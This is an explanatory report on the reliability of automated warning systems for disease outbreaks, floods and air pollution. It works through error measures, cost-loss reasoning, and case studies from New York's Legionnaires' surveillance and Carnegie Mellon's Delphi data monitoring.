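# Reliability and failure risks of AI warning systems for outbreaks, floods and air pollution in cities

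## How automated warnings work and how their errors are counted

An automated warning system monitors a stream of data for signs of a dangerous event so that people can act before harm occurs. Cities and health agencies use these systems for disease outbreaks, floods and air pollution, with data from sources such as emergency-room visits, news articles, river gauges and street-corner air sensors. Some of the software is recent AI, but much of it is ordinary statistics, and several well-documented failures involved no AI. Those failures are still relevant to AI systems, which usually take in the same data, also need an alarm threshold, and depend on the same phones and sirens to reach people.

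An *alert* is a message from a detection system to the staff who watch it, while a *warning* is a message from an authority or company to the public. Many alerts never lead to a warning, and often they shouldn't.

### From a measurement to an action

Getting people out of a hazard's way takes five steps: measurement, detection, decision, delivery and action. At a road underpass that floods, a gauge measures the water, and software compares the reading with a threshold and alerts a duty officer. The officer decides to close the road, a message goes to the barrier and drivers' phones, and the drivers turn round. The World Meteorological Organization's *Adding Value in the Early Warnings Value Chain* (2024) gives similar guidance, treating communication and decision support as parts of the system along with the weather science.

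Measurement can fail because a sensor breaks or because the data never covered most of the events. British surveillance of stomach illness relies mainly on samples that doctors send to laboratories, and most sick people never give one. According to *Review GIDE* (2025), a UK Health Security Agency study that tested language models on restaurant reviews, the usual systems miss at least 90% of cases. A large outbreak can still show up in the recorded cases, but a small one may not, however good the software that reads the laboratory reports.

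At the detection step, the software can miss a real event or flag one that isn't there. Most of the calculations below concern these two errors. People handle the decision step, and an officer may doubt the alert, lack the authority to act on it, or be asleep. Automation could shorten this step, but the International Telecommunication Union's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, a summary of a report from a UN-backed initiative, calls for human oversight of life-safety decisions. The human delay is therefore likely to remain.

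Warnings can also fail in delivery. In September 2020 Germany held its first nationwide alert day since reunification, and technical faults delayed the messages, including those to warning apps. The interior ministry declared the test a failure. In Liberia, the International Telecommunication Union and its partners combined maps of mobile reception and flood-prone land with an AI-generated population dataset, and found places where people at risk could not receive phone warnings because they lacked mobile coverage.

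In July 2021, ten months after Germany's failed warning test, floods killed 189 people there. AI played no part in the documented warning failures. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,315 residents of the two worst-hit states for *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*. In one state 35% had received no warning, and in the other 29%. Of those who were warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. These figures suggest that only about one in ten respondents both received a warning and expected very severe flooding. The researchers recruited largely through Facebook and reached few people over 80, who died in disproportionate numbers, so the true figures may have been worse.

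A warning succeeds only if all five steps in the chain work, and a better detector improves only one of them. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 59% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since the storm that floods the underpass can also cut the power to the gauge.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are statistical rules that compare today's count with recent ones. Health departments have long used a family of rules with the names C1, C2 and C3. For C2, the software takes the counts from a seven-day window that ended three days ago and works out their mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of the usual day-to-day spread. With today's count X, the score is

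S = max(0, (X − (μ + kσ)) / σ)

where k is a margin that the user chooses. If the mean is 35 visits, the standard deviation 10, k is 1 and today brings 60 visits, S comes to 1.5. The system raises an alert if S passes the threshold. C1 uses the seven days right up to yesterday, which lets the first days of an outbreak creep into the baseline and partly hide what follows. C3 adds up three days of C2 scores.

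None of these rules adjusts for the day of the week, though Mondays are busier. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) compared them with a regression that does, using three years of history and terms for weekday, month, holidays and long-term trend. (Syndromic surveillance means tracking symptoms and visit counts before diagnoses are confirmed.) The team added 310 simulated outbreak patterns to real hospital counts from Seattle and the surrounding county, and tuned every method to give one alert per 100 days on the unaltered data. The regression caught 54% of the outbreaks and C2 caught 39%. Where the normal level was 35 visits a day, the regression caught 84% of one-day surges of 35 extra patients but only 46% of surges of 20, and the surges it caught reliably were mostly ones an attentive doctor would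 have noticed anyway.

That regression is a simple trained prediction model, since it learned its weekday and seasonal effects from past data. Such a model turns a set of inputs into a probability, after being fitted to years whose outcomes are known. *DESA* (Joshy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes free software of this type for influenza. Its inputs are the share of pupils absent from school that day and over the preceding days, plus the time of year. It estimates the probability of at least one laboratory-confirmed influenza case that day and issues an alert when the probability exceeds a threshold chosen from past seasons. Neural networks that forecast weather or river levels work the same way, with far more inputs and parameters. All of these models need past data to learn from. The DESA software gives no alerts in its first year, and school closures of varying length during the pandemic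 interrupted the collection of its data.

Language models are useful when the evidence is text. A health agency can use one to classify news reports or social media posts, work that used to require many people or an unreliable list of keywords. In *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025) gave seven models posts about conjunctivitis (pink eye) and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that each post described a real outbreak, along with the outbreak's size, severity and cause. GPT-4 rarely named a cause that the specialists had not, but it identified only 32% to 71% of those they had, depending on the cause. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well do better. The study's finding about the human experts is less likely to become outdated. Their severity ratings, which served as the answer key, were unreliable,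 since the experts agreed less with one another (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the model (0.69).

### Counting hits and errors

Whatever the detector, scoring it comes down to a table with two rows and two columns: the system raised an alert or didn't, and the event happened or didn't. Take a system that issues one verdict a day for a hazard that strikes on 4 days in a year. Suppose it flags 90% of the event days and correctly leaves 95% of the quiet days alone. Over many such years the averages are these:

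| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3.6 hits | 18.05 false alarms | 21.65 |
| No alert | 0.4 misses | 342.95 correct quiet days | 343.35 |
| Total | 4 | 361 | 365 |

All the usual measures are ratios of cells in this table.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, probability of detection) | share of events that the system flagged | 3.6 / 4 = 90% |
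| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of alerts that match an event | 3.6 / 21.65 = 17% |
| Specificity | share of quiet days without an alert | 342.95 / 361 = 95% |
| False alarm ratio | share of alerts with no event | 18.05 / 21.65 = 83% |
| False alarm rate | share of quiet days with an alert | 18.05 / 361 = 5% |

The false alarm ratio is one minus precision, and the false alarm rate is one minus specificity. Both measures use the same 18 false alarms but divide them by different totals, so a vendor could truthfully advertise this system as having "a false alarm rate of 5%" even though five in six of its alerts are wrong.

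Specialists in warnings also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that only about one warning in four was followed by a tornado. This figure is a ratio, as they acknowledged in a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). They also reviewed 26 articles in American meteorological journals that used these terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) gives the standard formula for the ratio but notes that some calculations divide by the total number of cases instead, which produces a third quantity. DESA's "false alarm rate" is also a ratio. For a school year with a successful alert, it is the number of false alerts divided by that number plus one. Three false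 alerts before a successful one therefore give 0.75, whereas three days with false alerts in a school year would be a rate of a few percent. The only safe way to tell which quantity is being reported is to check the denominator.

The table also assumes that the event days are known. The record of those days, called the reference record, is often the weakest part of an evaluation. Jackson and colleagues chose not to report specificity because their "quiet" hospital data certainly contained the yearly influenza season and probably contained outbreaks that nobody had recognised. A correct alert on one of those days would be counted as false. They fixed the overall alert rate instead, which does not require assuming that the quiet data contained no outbreaks.

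Counting errors requires a rule for when a warning matches an event. In DESA, the reference date is the day of the second of two consecutive confirmed influenza cases that fall within a week. An alert up to 14 days before that date counts as true, and an earlier one counts as false. For floods, the rule must also specify an area. Until 2010, the US National Weather Service issued and checked its flash flood warnings by whole counties. It has since used smaller areas shaped to the storm, which make a correct warning harder because the flood must occur inside them.

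The table does not show lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, yet a hit that comes only two minutes ahead may be useless. Average lead times can also mislead. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* defines the US figure as the mean number of minutes from warning to onset over all reported flash floods, including those that had no warning. An average of one hour could therefore mean that every flood had an hour's warning, or that half had two hours and the rest had none. An outbreak has usually begun before any data exist, so evaluators tend to count the days from the first cases to the warning.

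Lowering the warning threshold makes the system react to weaker signs, which raises recall and usually lead time but lowers specificity. Unlike moving the threshold, a better model or better data can improve recall and specificity at once. The US Department of Commerce's Office of Inspector General found in 2025 that the National Weather Service had met its goal for the tornado false alarm ratio in 9 of 12 years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. This record is consistent with forecasters having become too careful about false alarms, though it could have other causes.

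### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

If a hazard occurs on 4 days a year, a detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity will average 3.6 hits and about 18 false alarms a year, because the other 361 days all give it a chance to raise a false alarm. Only about one alert in six is real. For a hazard that occurs on 40 days a year, the same detector yields 36 hits and about 16 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that are real, rises to 69%. Precision measured during an epidemic winter, or on a test set in which half the examples are outbreaks, is therefore a poor guide to precision in an ordinary year.

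Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, is misleading for rare events. In the example it is 95%, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99%. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, uses the tornado forecasts that the American meteorologist John Finley published in 1884. Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's 72 false alarms give a false alarm ratio of 72% but a false alarm rate of 2.6%.

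False alarms add up as a system monitors more data streams. A health department tracks many combinations of symptom, district and age group, and the system checks each one every day. With 100 streams and no outbreak in any of them, a specificity of 95% produces an average of five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. They may not arrive evenly, since a holiday or a cold snap can push many streams over the threshold together. Reducing them to one a week would take a specificity of about 99.86% in every stream, and a threshold that strict lowers recall. In the Seattle test, the best method missed nearly half the outbreaks when set to one alert per 100 days, a rate that would still produce about one alert a day across 100 streams.

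### When an unreliable alert is worth acting on

How many false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that the event will happen, C the cost of protective action, and L the loss that the action would prevent. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C / L

Under what forecasters call the cost-loss rule, a user should take a precaution when the probability of the event exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. In an example from Palmer and Richardson (2014), *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so a user should take it whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Suppose closing an underpass for a day costs a city 20,000 euros in delays and staff time, and would prevent 400,000 euros of damage if there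 were a flood. The threshold is then 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%. At a flood probability of 3%, the expected loss is 12,000 euros, which is less than the cost of closing, so the road should stay open. At 10%, the expected loss is 40,000 euros and the road should close.

If the detector from the worked example guards this underpass, the costs over an average year are as follows.

| Policy | Closures | Floods with road open | Cost in euros |
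|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | 4 | 1,600,000 |
| Close every day | 365 | 0 | 7,300,000 |
| Close on every alert (recall 90%, specificity 95%) | 21.65 | 0.4 | 593,000 |
| Stricter threshold (recall 50%, specificity 99%) | 5.6 | 2 | 912,000 |
| Perfect foresight | 4 | 0 | 80,000 |

The detector saves the city about a million euros a year, although five of its six alerts are false. With the stricter setting, about one alert in three is correct, more than twice the share, but it costs the city over 300,000 euros more because each extra missed flood wipes out the savings from 20 avoided closures. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the general condition under which a warning system beats never acting. This condition can be rearranged to show that precision must exceed C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. For the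 underpass, that allows up to 19 false alarms per hit before the system stops paying for itself. CAWCR likewise notes that deliberately forecasting too much fog at airports can be justified because a miss is so costly.

All this rests on assumptions, and the most relevant one for AI is that the model is calibrated, meaning that the event follows on about one in twenty of the days it rates at 5%. A neural network's score between 0 and 1 need not be calibrated, nor need a percentage that a language model attaches to a social media post. Models with similar overall scores can also differ in how well they support a particular decision. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared an AI weather model with the main physics-based system of the European weather centre ECMWF, using forecasts for 2021. The two performed similarly on standard measures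 of temperature forecasts. The researchers then simulated a user who must decide whether to start heat protection, and checked how closely the costs the user would expect from each model's forecasts matched the costs that followed. The AI model often did better when the danger point lay at high temperatures, and did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, but in other settings its advantage shrank or reversed. The researchers found no ready-made cost functions and had to invent them, so the study can't show which model a particular city should buy, but it does give a good reason to test a model at the threshold where the city will use it.

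The rule also assumes that the action prevents all the damage. If closing the underpass averted only half of it, L would be 200,000 euros and the threshold would be 10%. Costs and losses must also be expressed in the same unit, which is hard for traffic delays and much harder for deaths. Finally, the rule counts only C for each false alarm and ignores any effect on whether people respond next time.

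Finally, the rule minimises average loss, but a city may care more about avoiding a ruinous month. Stephenson considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, and a forecasting system of moderate skill. Average loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of about 8%, when the system catches slightly under half the events. To minimise the total cost of the worst one month in a hundred, the user should accept a false alarm rate of 23%. By his formula, the system then catches about three-quarters of events and gives about seven alerts a month, nine in ten of them false. His calculation treats each day as independent of the last, although heatwaves and floods are not independent from day to day, and he notes that clustering generally makes the total loss even more variable.

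For the most extreme events, lowering the average loss and protecting against very large losses require different warning rates. If a system's recall falls towards zero as events get rarer, which Stephenson considers typical, it lowers the average loss only by issuing warnings far less often than the events occur. A city that wants protection from the very large losses has to warn more often than that, and in most years it will bear the expense of the warnings without any benefit.

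## New York City: finding outbreaks in emergency-room and laboratory reports

New York City's health department looks for outbreaks in emergency-room complaints and laboratory reports. The complaints reach it within about a day but reveal little about the cause of an illness. The laboratory reports identify the disease, but they come later and cover only patients whom a doctor decided to test. The department searches this data with keyword matching and ordinary statistics, not AI. Its staff have published tests of their methods, some with poor results.

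### From a complaint to a count

Emergency-room staff enter each patient's reason for visiting as free text, known as the chief complaint. Every day the hospital sends this text to the health department, along with the time of the visit and the patient's age, sex and ZIP code. When *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) described the system, it included 51 emergency departments, which handled about 98% of the city's emergency visits.

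A program searches each complaint for keywords. "Cough", "sore throat" and "fever" point to influenza-like illness, while other words point to diarrhoea, vomiting or asthma. The program allows for misspellings, abbreviations and negations such as "no fever". It then adds up the day's visits for each syndrome. A statistical rule compares the totals with those of recent days, for the whole city and for each hospital and ZIP code, and raises an alert if one is unusually high. An analyst checks the individual visits behind the alert for odd patterns in age or time of arrival, and contacts the emergency room if something looks suspicious.

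Sorting emergency-room visits by syndrome misses some patients. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a review by Getsova and Rangelova (2026), cites an early American study in which this sorting had a recall of 44% and a specificity of 97%. At that recall, a food-poisoning outbreak that sent 30 people to emergency rooms would add only about 13 to the day's count.

### How many extra patients C2 needs

C2, the rule that compares the latest count with a recent week, shows how much room an outbreak has to hide. Take seven invented daily counts of diarrhoea visits: 140, 150, 135, 145, 155, 148 and 142. Their mean is 145 and their standard deviation is about 6.7. In its usual setting, C2 raises an alert when a count lies at least three standard deviations above the mean, so the alert line is

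145 + 3 × 6.7 ≈ 165

Suppose bad food sends 15 extra people to emergency rooms on a day that would otherwise have had 145 visits. The total of 160 is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is too low to trigger an alert. Triggering one would take 21 extra patients that day, or 31 on a day that would otherwise have had 135 visits.

Real counts are less steady. Diarrhoea visits in New York averaged 144 a day in 2010 and 2011 but ranged from 65 to 309. Much of that variation is seasonal, and a one-week window follows the seasons fairly well. But if the standard deviation within one week rose to 20, the alarm threshold would rise to 205, and nearly 60 extra patients could go undetected.

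In New York, the department used a scan statistic for its daily citywide check, comparing the latest one, two or three days with the 14 days before. Mathes and colleagues studied whether C2 or any other candidate method would do better.

### Ten methods and 420 simulated outbreaks

Mathes and colleagues tested six methods that monitor citywide counts and four that look for geographic clusters. They tuned the methods on data from 2007 to 2009. For the test, they made copies of the real counts for all 730 days of 2010 and 2011 and inserted one simulated outbreak into each copy. They made 300 copies for the citywide methods (60 for each of five syndromes) and 120 for the cluster methods.

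The outbreaks were of three kinds: one-day surges, cases spread over 3, 5 or 15 days to imitate a single shared exposure, and cases spread over 15 to 32 days to imitate person-to-person spread. Each kind came in three sizes, which the results list as one, two and three standard deviations. The team compared the methods at a specificity of 95%, the lowest at which the department would look further into an alert.

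The best citywide method, Holt-Winters smoothing, had an overall recall of 19%. It forecasts each day's count from past counts, giving recent days more weight and allowing for trend and season. The table shows the overall figures beside the detailed results for one-day surges.

| Method | Overall recall | Smallest one-day surges | Largest one-day surges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters smoothing | 19% | 30% | 95% |
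| ARIMA (a model of how each day depends on earlier ones) | 16% | 20% | 95% |
| Regression with weekday and holiday terms | 15% | 0% | 75% |
| C2, modified | 13% | 20% | 75% |
| Scan statistic (the city's own method) | 11% | 5% | 35% |
| CUSUM (a running total of excesses) | under 2% | 0% | 10% |

The overall figures do not fit the detailed ones. Holt-Winters caught at least 27% of the outbreaks in every one of the nine combinations of shape and size, and roughly half on average, so its overall figure cannot be 19%. Mathes and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the 19% is best treated as uncertain. The detailed results and the paper's discussion also put C2 ahead of the regression, but the headline numbers do not. Jackson and colleagues found the regression ahead of C2 in Seattle. Mathes and colleagues attribute the difference from Seattle to two changes they had made to C2, an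 adjustment for the total number of emergency visits and a higher minimum for the standard deviation.

The higher figures for longer outbreaks may partly reflect chance, because the study counted an outbreak as caught if a method raised an alert on any of its days. A detector that raised alerts at random on 5% of days would catch 14% of three-day outbreaks and 54% of 15-day ones, if its alerts were independent. The average for outbreaks of 3, 5 and 15 days would be about 30%. Holt-Winters caught 27% of the small shared-exposure outbreaks and 33% of the medium ones, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Real false alarms tend to bunch together, which would make chance catches somewhat rarer. The methods also raised alerts on at most 8% of outbreak days, not much above the 5% expected on ordinary days. The one-day surges are a cleaner test, because random alerts would catch only 5% of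 them. The better methods could find a large one-day surge but usually missed a small one.

Precision was below 7% for every method, partly because of the test's design. The researchers chose to insert one outbreak in 730 days, and a method with a specificity of 95% will raise about 36 alerts on the other days. Even a perfect detector of one-day surges would then have one correct alert in 37, a precision of just under 3%. As in the Seattle test, the real counts also contained unrecognised outbreaks, which lowered the measured precision further. The precision figure therefore can't show how often the department's daily alerts are wrong. The number of alerts is more informative. At this setting, five citywide syndromes would produce a total of about 90 alerts a year even if there were no outbreaks.

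The map methods did much worse. The city's spatial scan found 3% of the outbreaks, a Bayesian regression found 2%, and the other two methods found none. Even among the largest outbreaks, the spatial scan found only 8%. An average ZIP code had four respiratory visits a day, with a standard deviation of five, and a typical simulated outbreak added two. The scoring was also strict, because a day counted as correctly quiet only if none of the 183 ZIP codes had an alert. If ZIP codes behaved independently, each would have needed a specificity of about 99.97%. The Bayesian regression was more elaborate than the spatial scan but did slightly worse, and it took ten weeks to program, compared with three days for the scan.

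Mathes and colleagues concluded that emergency-room counts are more useful for following an event that is already under way, such as an influenza season or a heat emergency, than for finding a small cluster. Getsova and Rangelova are a little more favourable. They report that in many studies, syndromic data showed signs of an outbreak two to fourteen days before routine laboratory reporting did. But they selected studies by topic, did not rate the quality of those studies, and describe the evidence as mixed.

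A language model could replace the keyword list, since it can recognise that "can't keep anything down" means vomiting. This may improve outbreak detection less than it improves the classification of individual visits. If recall on those visits rose from 44% to 90%, an outbreak would add about twice as many patients to the count, but so would ordinary illness, and the daily swings in the baseline would grow. A model might help more by keeping irrelevant visits out of the count, or by detecting details that no syndrome captures, such as several patients mentioning the same restaurant. To learn whether a model helps it find outbreaks sooner, the department would need to insert artificial outbreaks into the data, as in the New York study, or, better, run a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data without affecting decisions and staff compare its alerts with those of the existing system.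 Comparing the model's labels with those of experts, as Deiner and colleagues did for posts about pink eye, would not answer that question.

### Scanning reports of specific diseases

The department's other search has a better record. Doctors and laboratories send the department about 1,000 reports a day on more than 70 diseases that they must report by law. Since 2014 it has used a free program, SaTScan, to scan the reports for 35 of these diseases every morning (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016, *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA*). The scan includes every report, even if staff have not confirmed the case, because waiting for confirmation would take days.

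Nobody has to tell the software where an outbreak might be or how long it has lasted. It draws circles of growing size around the centre of each of the city's 2,216 census tracts, and combines each circle with periods of up to 30 days that run to the latest day of data. For every combination it compares the observed number of cases with an expected number:

expected cases = the area's past share of the city's cases × the city's cases in the current period

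In an example from *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial by the New York team, five census tracts had 2.3% of the city's cases in the past, so they are expected to have 2.3 of its 100 current cases. A summer rise across the whole city therefore doesn't set off an alert, and neither does a neighbourhood where doctors have always tested more.

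The software scores each combination of circle and period by how poorly chance explains the excess of cases, and it keeps the highest score. With so many combinations, some will always look striking, so the software estimates how high the best score would be by chance alone. It shuffles the dates among the cases, which destroys any real clustering, then repeats the whole search and records the highest score. It does this 999 times. If the real data's highest score ranks second among the resulting 1,000, the probability p of a score at least that high by chance is 2/1,000, or 0.002.

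For daily scans, the department turns this probability into a *recurrence interval*, which is simply 1/p in days. A p of 0.002 gives 500 days. This means that in 500 days of scanning for one disease, chance alone should produce about one cluster at least that unusual. The usual scientific cut-off of p < 0.05 would be a poor threshold here, since it allows a false alarm every 20 days for each disease, or about 18 a year. New York sets its threshold at 100 days. (Ranking against 999 shuffles can't give an interval longer than 1,000 days, so the much longer intervals in later reports require extrapolation.)

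Greene and colleagues ran 38 such analyses a day, because they scanned three diseases a second time for young children only. At one chance alert per 100 days each, the analyses could have produced nearly 140 false alarms a year. They produced 28 alerts in total, which staff considered a reasonable number to investigate. The total was lower partly because rare diseases produce chance alerts less often, and many of them produced no alerts. Legionnaires' disease produced about nine alerts with recurrence intervals of more than a year, compared with about one expected by chance. Most of those nine were probably not due to chance, though this does not establish that the cases behind each alert had a common source.

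A cluster with a long recurrence interval also may not be worth acting on. One giardiasis cluster in the Bronx had an interval of 1,000 days and turned out to be six members of a household who had caught the parasite while travelling abroad. The scan had correctly detected an unusual cluster, but the department had no action to take.

### The first alert in the South Bronx

Legionnaires' disease is a severe pneumonia that people catch by inhaling droplets of water containing *Legionella* bacteria. In cities the droplets often come from cooling towers, the rooftop units that remove heat from large buildings. Antibiotics work well if doctors recognise the disease early.

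On Friday, July 17, 2015, the scan detected a cluster of eight cases over eight days in the South Bronx, with a recurrence interval of 500 days. Staff investigating individual cases independently noticed the increase on Monday, July 20, and a hospital infection-control nurse phoned to report it the next day. The outbreak caused 138 cases and 16 deaths, all linked to one cooling tower, according to *Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreak Caused by Endemic Strain of Legionella pneumophila*.

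The software detected the outbreak three days before people did, and those days included a weekend. This lead was useful because early treatment matters for this disease, but people would have found the outbreak without the software. The scan made more difference in Brooklyn the previous autumn, when it detected nine cases of shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection. The department doesn't routinely investigate single cases of shigellosis, so Greene and colleagues attribute the early discovery to the scan alone. Staff then visited schools and daycare centres to promote handwashing. But the outbreak had begun in late October, the alert came on November 14, and cases did not subside until March.

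The space-time permutation scan, which found these outbreaks, was one of the two methods that caught none of the simulated clusters in the emergency-room data. It did better here because the laboratory data have far fewer background cases. New York had about 434 reported cases of Legionnaires' disease a year, so the whole city would expect nine or ten in eight days, and a neighbourhood with 2% of them would expect a fifth of a case. Eight cases in that neighbourhood would stand out, whereas eight extra patients with coughs and fevers would go unnoticed among the city's respiratory visits, which averaged 793 a day. However, a case appears in the laboratory data only after someone is ill enough to seek care, receives the right test and gets a positive result. An unknown disease has no such test, which is one reason to keep watching emergency rooms as well.

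### Clusters that the scan misses

The scan's success in New York was not repeated in less crowded places. In *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015*, Edens, Alden and colleagues (2019) applied the scan to several years of past Legionnaires' reports from all or part of ten states, simulating daily use by health departments. It raised 39 alerts, none of which matched any of the 36 clusters that health departments had investigated by traditional means in that period. A stricter threshold cut the alerts to seven, and none of those matched either.

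The scan could not have detected 19 of the 36 known clusters. Fourteen involved travel, and a scan of home addresses cannot link hotel guests who fall ill after returning to different towns. The other five had gaps between cases too long for the 90-day window. The remaining 17 could in principle have been detected, but known clusters were small, with a median of two cases. Investigators often link two such patients easily by asking where they have been.

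Edens and colleagues could not go back and investigate the 39 alerts, so some may have been real clusters that everyone had overlooked. But when they repeated the search with all five years of data at once, they found no significant cluster, which makes chance the likelier explanation. They suggested that New York might be different because a dense city has many cases and many cooling towers, so staff can't easily tell by eye whether several nearby cases belong to the same cluster.

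New Jersey's results fall in between. *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey* (Gleason and Ross, 2022) describes weekly scans throughout 2019 that found three clusters large enough to investigate. The first had three cases and a recurrence interval of 130 days, rising to 175. Interviewers found no shared exposure and no further cases followed, so it may have been a false alarm. The second grew until its interval reached 8,130 years. Its patients lived in 15 municipalities, many with separate health departments that could see only their own cases. The statistics helped the state justify calling in federal investigators, who found several suspect water devices but no definite source. In the third, six patients had visited the same hardware store, which had kept a filled hot tub running on display for months.

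Gleason and Ross used four combinations of settings and got different results from each. Scans with 30-day windows detected clusters earlier, while scans with 90-day windows included more cases and gave longer recurrence intervals. Running all four can produce more chance alerts because the software does not adjust its recurrence intervals for the extra scans. If each scan allows one chance alert per 100 days, the four together could produce up to four in that time.

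Levin-Rector and colleagues list other weaknesses they have met in New York. An earlier outbreak in the same neighbourhood raises the area's expected count and can hide the next one, unless staff remove the old cases from the data. Duplicate reports or wrong addresses can create false clusters. A fall in cases elsewhere in the city can also make one district stand out even though nothing has changed there. The team has no complete list of true outbreaks to score the system against, so they recommend replaying at least one known outbreak to see how soon the scan would have caught it. This is a sensible check on recall, but it can't reveal outbreaks that were never found.

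### Central Harlem and the Upper East Side

On July 25, 2025, the scan raised the alert for another large outbreak. It detected eight positive urine tests for *Legionella* among people who lived within a kilometre of one another, according to *Outbreak of Legionnaires’ Disease Associated with Cooling Tower Systems in Central Harlem* (McGibbon, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The software rated the cluster "very strong", a label that Levin-Rector and colleagues use for recurrence intervals of at least 100 years. Within hours, staff had confirmed five of the eight cases.

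That September, acting health commissioner Morse (2025) testified to the City Council in *Legionnaires’ Disease, Cooling Tower Inspections, and Keeping New Yorkers Safe*. Morse credited epidemiologists who look for trends in case reports, but did not mention the scan. The two accounts are compatible, since epidemiologists receive the alerts and decide how to respond, but only the later account makes the software's role clear.

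The department made its decision and issued its warning on the same day, telling people in the affected ZIP codes to seek care if they had flu-like symptoms. Its accounts differ on when it alerted doctors. Morse gives July 25, while McGibbon and colleagues give July 28. By July 28 inspectors had taken samples from 43 cooling tower systems. Rapid tests for *Legionella* DNA came back within a day or two, and by August 1 the owners of every tower that tested positive had increased its disinfectant. The last patient to fall ill developed symptoms on August 9. The outbreak had 118 confirmed cases and seven deaths.

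The scan could not show which tower to clean, so the city relied on a register of cooling towers set up after the 2015 outbreak. One tower was missing from the register, and staff found it only because someone knew of a new building in the neighbourhood and suspected it might have one. Genetic tests later matched bacteria from the patients to two towers, including the unregistered one, which had much higher levels of *Legionella* than the other.

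A year later, on July 2, the NYC Health Department (2026) announced a likely cluster on the Upper East Side, when only two cases were confirmed and other results were pending. It did not say whether the scan or a staff member had noticed the cluster first. The department reported 92 cases and seven deaths on July 31 (NYC Health Department, 2026). By early September there were 94 cases and 11 deaths, according to ABC7 New York's *City officials face scrutiny over response to Legionnaires' cluster that killed 11* (2026).

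More than 90% of the patients in the July count had developed symptoms before July 7. Symptoms take at least two days to appear, so nearly all of the patients had breathed in the bacteria by July 4, two days after the announcement. Cleaning the towers faster could have prevented very few of these infections, although the warning may have brought some patients to a doctor sooner. The alert threshold could not have been much lower than two confirmed cases. Most of the delay was between infection and a laboratory report. Emergency-room complaints arrive earlier than laboratory reports, but this outbreak would have added perhaps five to ten respiratory visits a day to a citywide count that normally varies by hundreds.

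## Delphi: too many alerts and missing health data

New York's daily scan of laboratory reports raises so few alerts that staff can look into each one. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University checks far more data, up to 5 million data points a day. It collects health data from across the United States and publishes it for health officials, forecasters and journalists. The group switched off its first monitoring system because it raised too many alerts. The current system ranks data points by how unusual they are, and three reviewers work down the list.

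Delphi's reviewers look for signs of outbreaks and for faults in the data, which can mislead everyone who uses the numbers. Delphi does not issue warnings to the public.

### Why fixed thresholds failed

By 2023 Delphi was receiving 3 to 4 million data points a day in 200,000 to 300,000 streams, according to *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024). That was about a thousand times its intake three years earlier. A stream is one measure in one place, such as the share of doctor visits in a county that involve COVID-like symptoms. There are more points than streams because each day brings both new figures and corrections to old ones.

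The first system worked much like the C2 rule, with a threshold such as three standard deviations from the predicted value. If health data followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of values would fall that far from the prediction by chance. With 5 million data points, that would mean 13,500 alerts a day.

Joshi (2024) explains in *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* why a stricter threshold did not solve the problem. Delphi tried cutting the share of flagged points from 1% to 0.01%, but learning to recognise a one-in-10,000 day would take about 27 years of data, and its streams had only a few hundred days. With so little history, software can establish only that a value is the most extreme on record, which is true of thousands of values every day. Even a method that also used the history of neighbouring regions left about 14,000 points tied for first place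 each day. Self-adjusting thresholds missed important events in streams that did not suit the formula, and tuning hundreds of signals by hand was too much work.

Thresholds also make alerts hard to interpret. In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer who sees only uninteresting alerts can't tell whether the day is uneventful or the threshold is wrong. If staff keep adjusting the system until its alerts match their expectations, it will mostly find the kinds of event they already know about and may miss a new pathogen.

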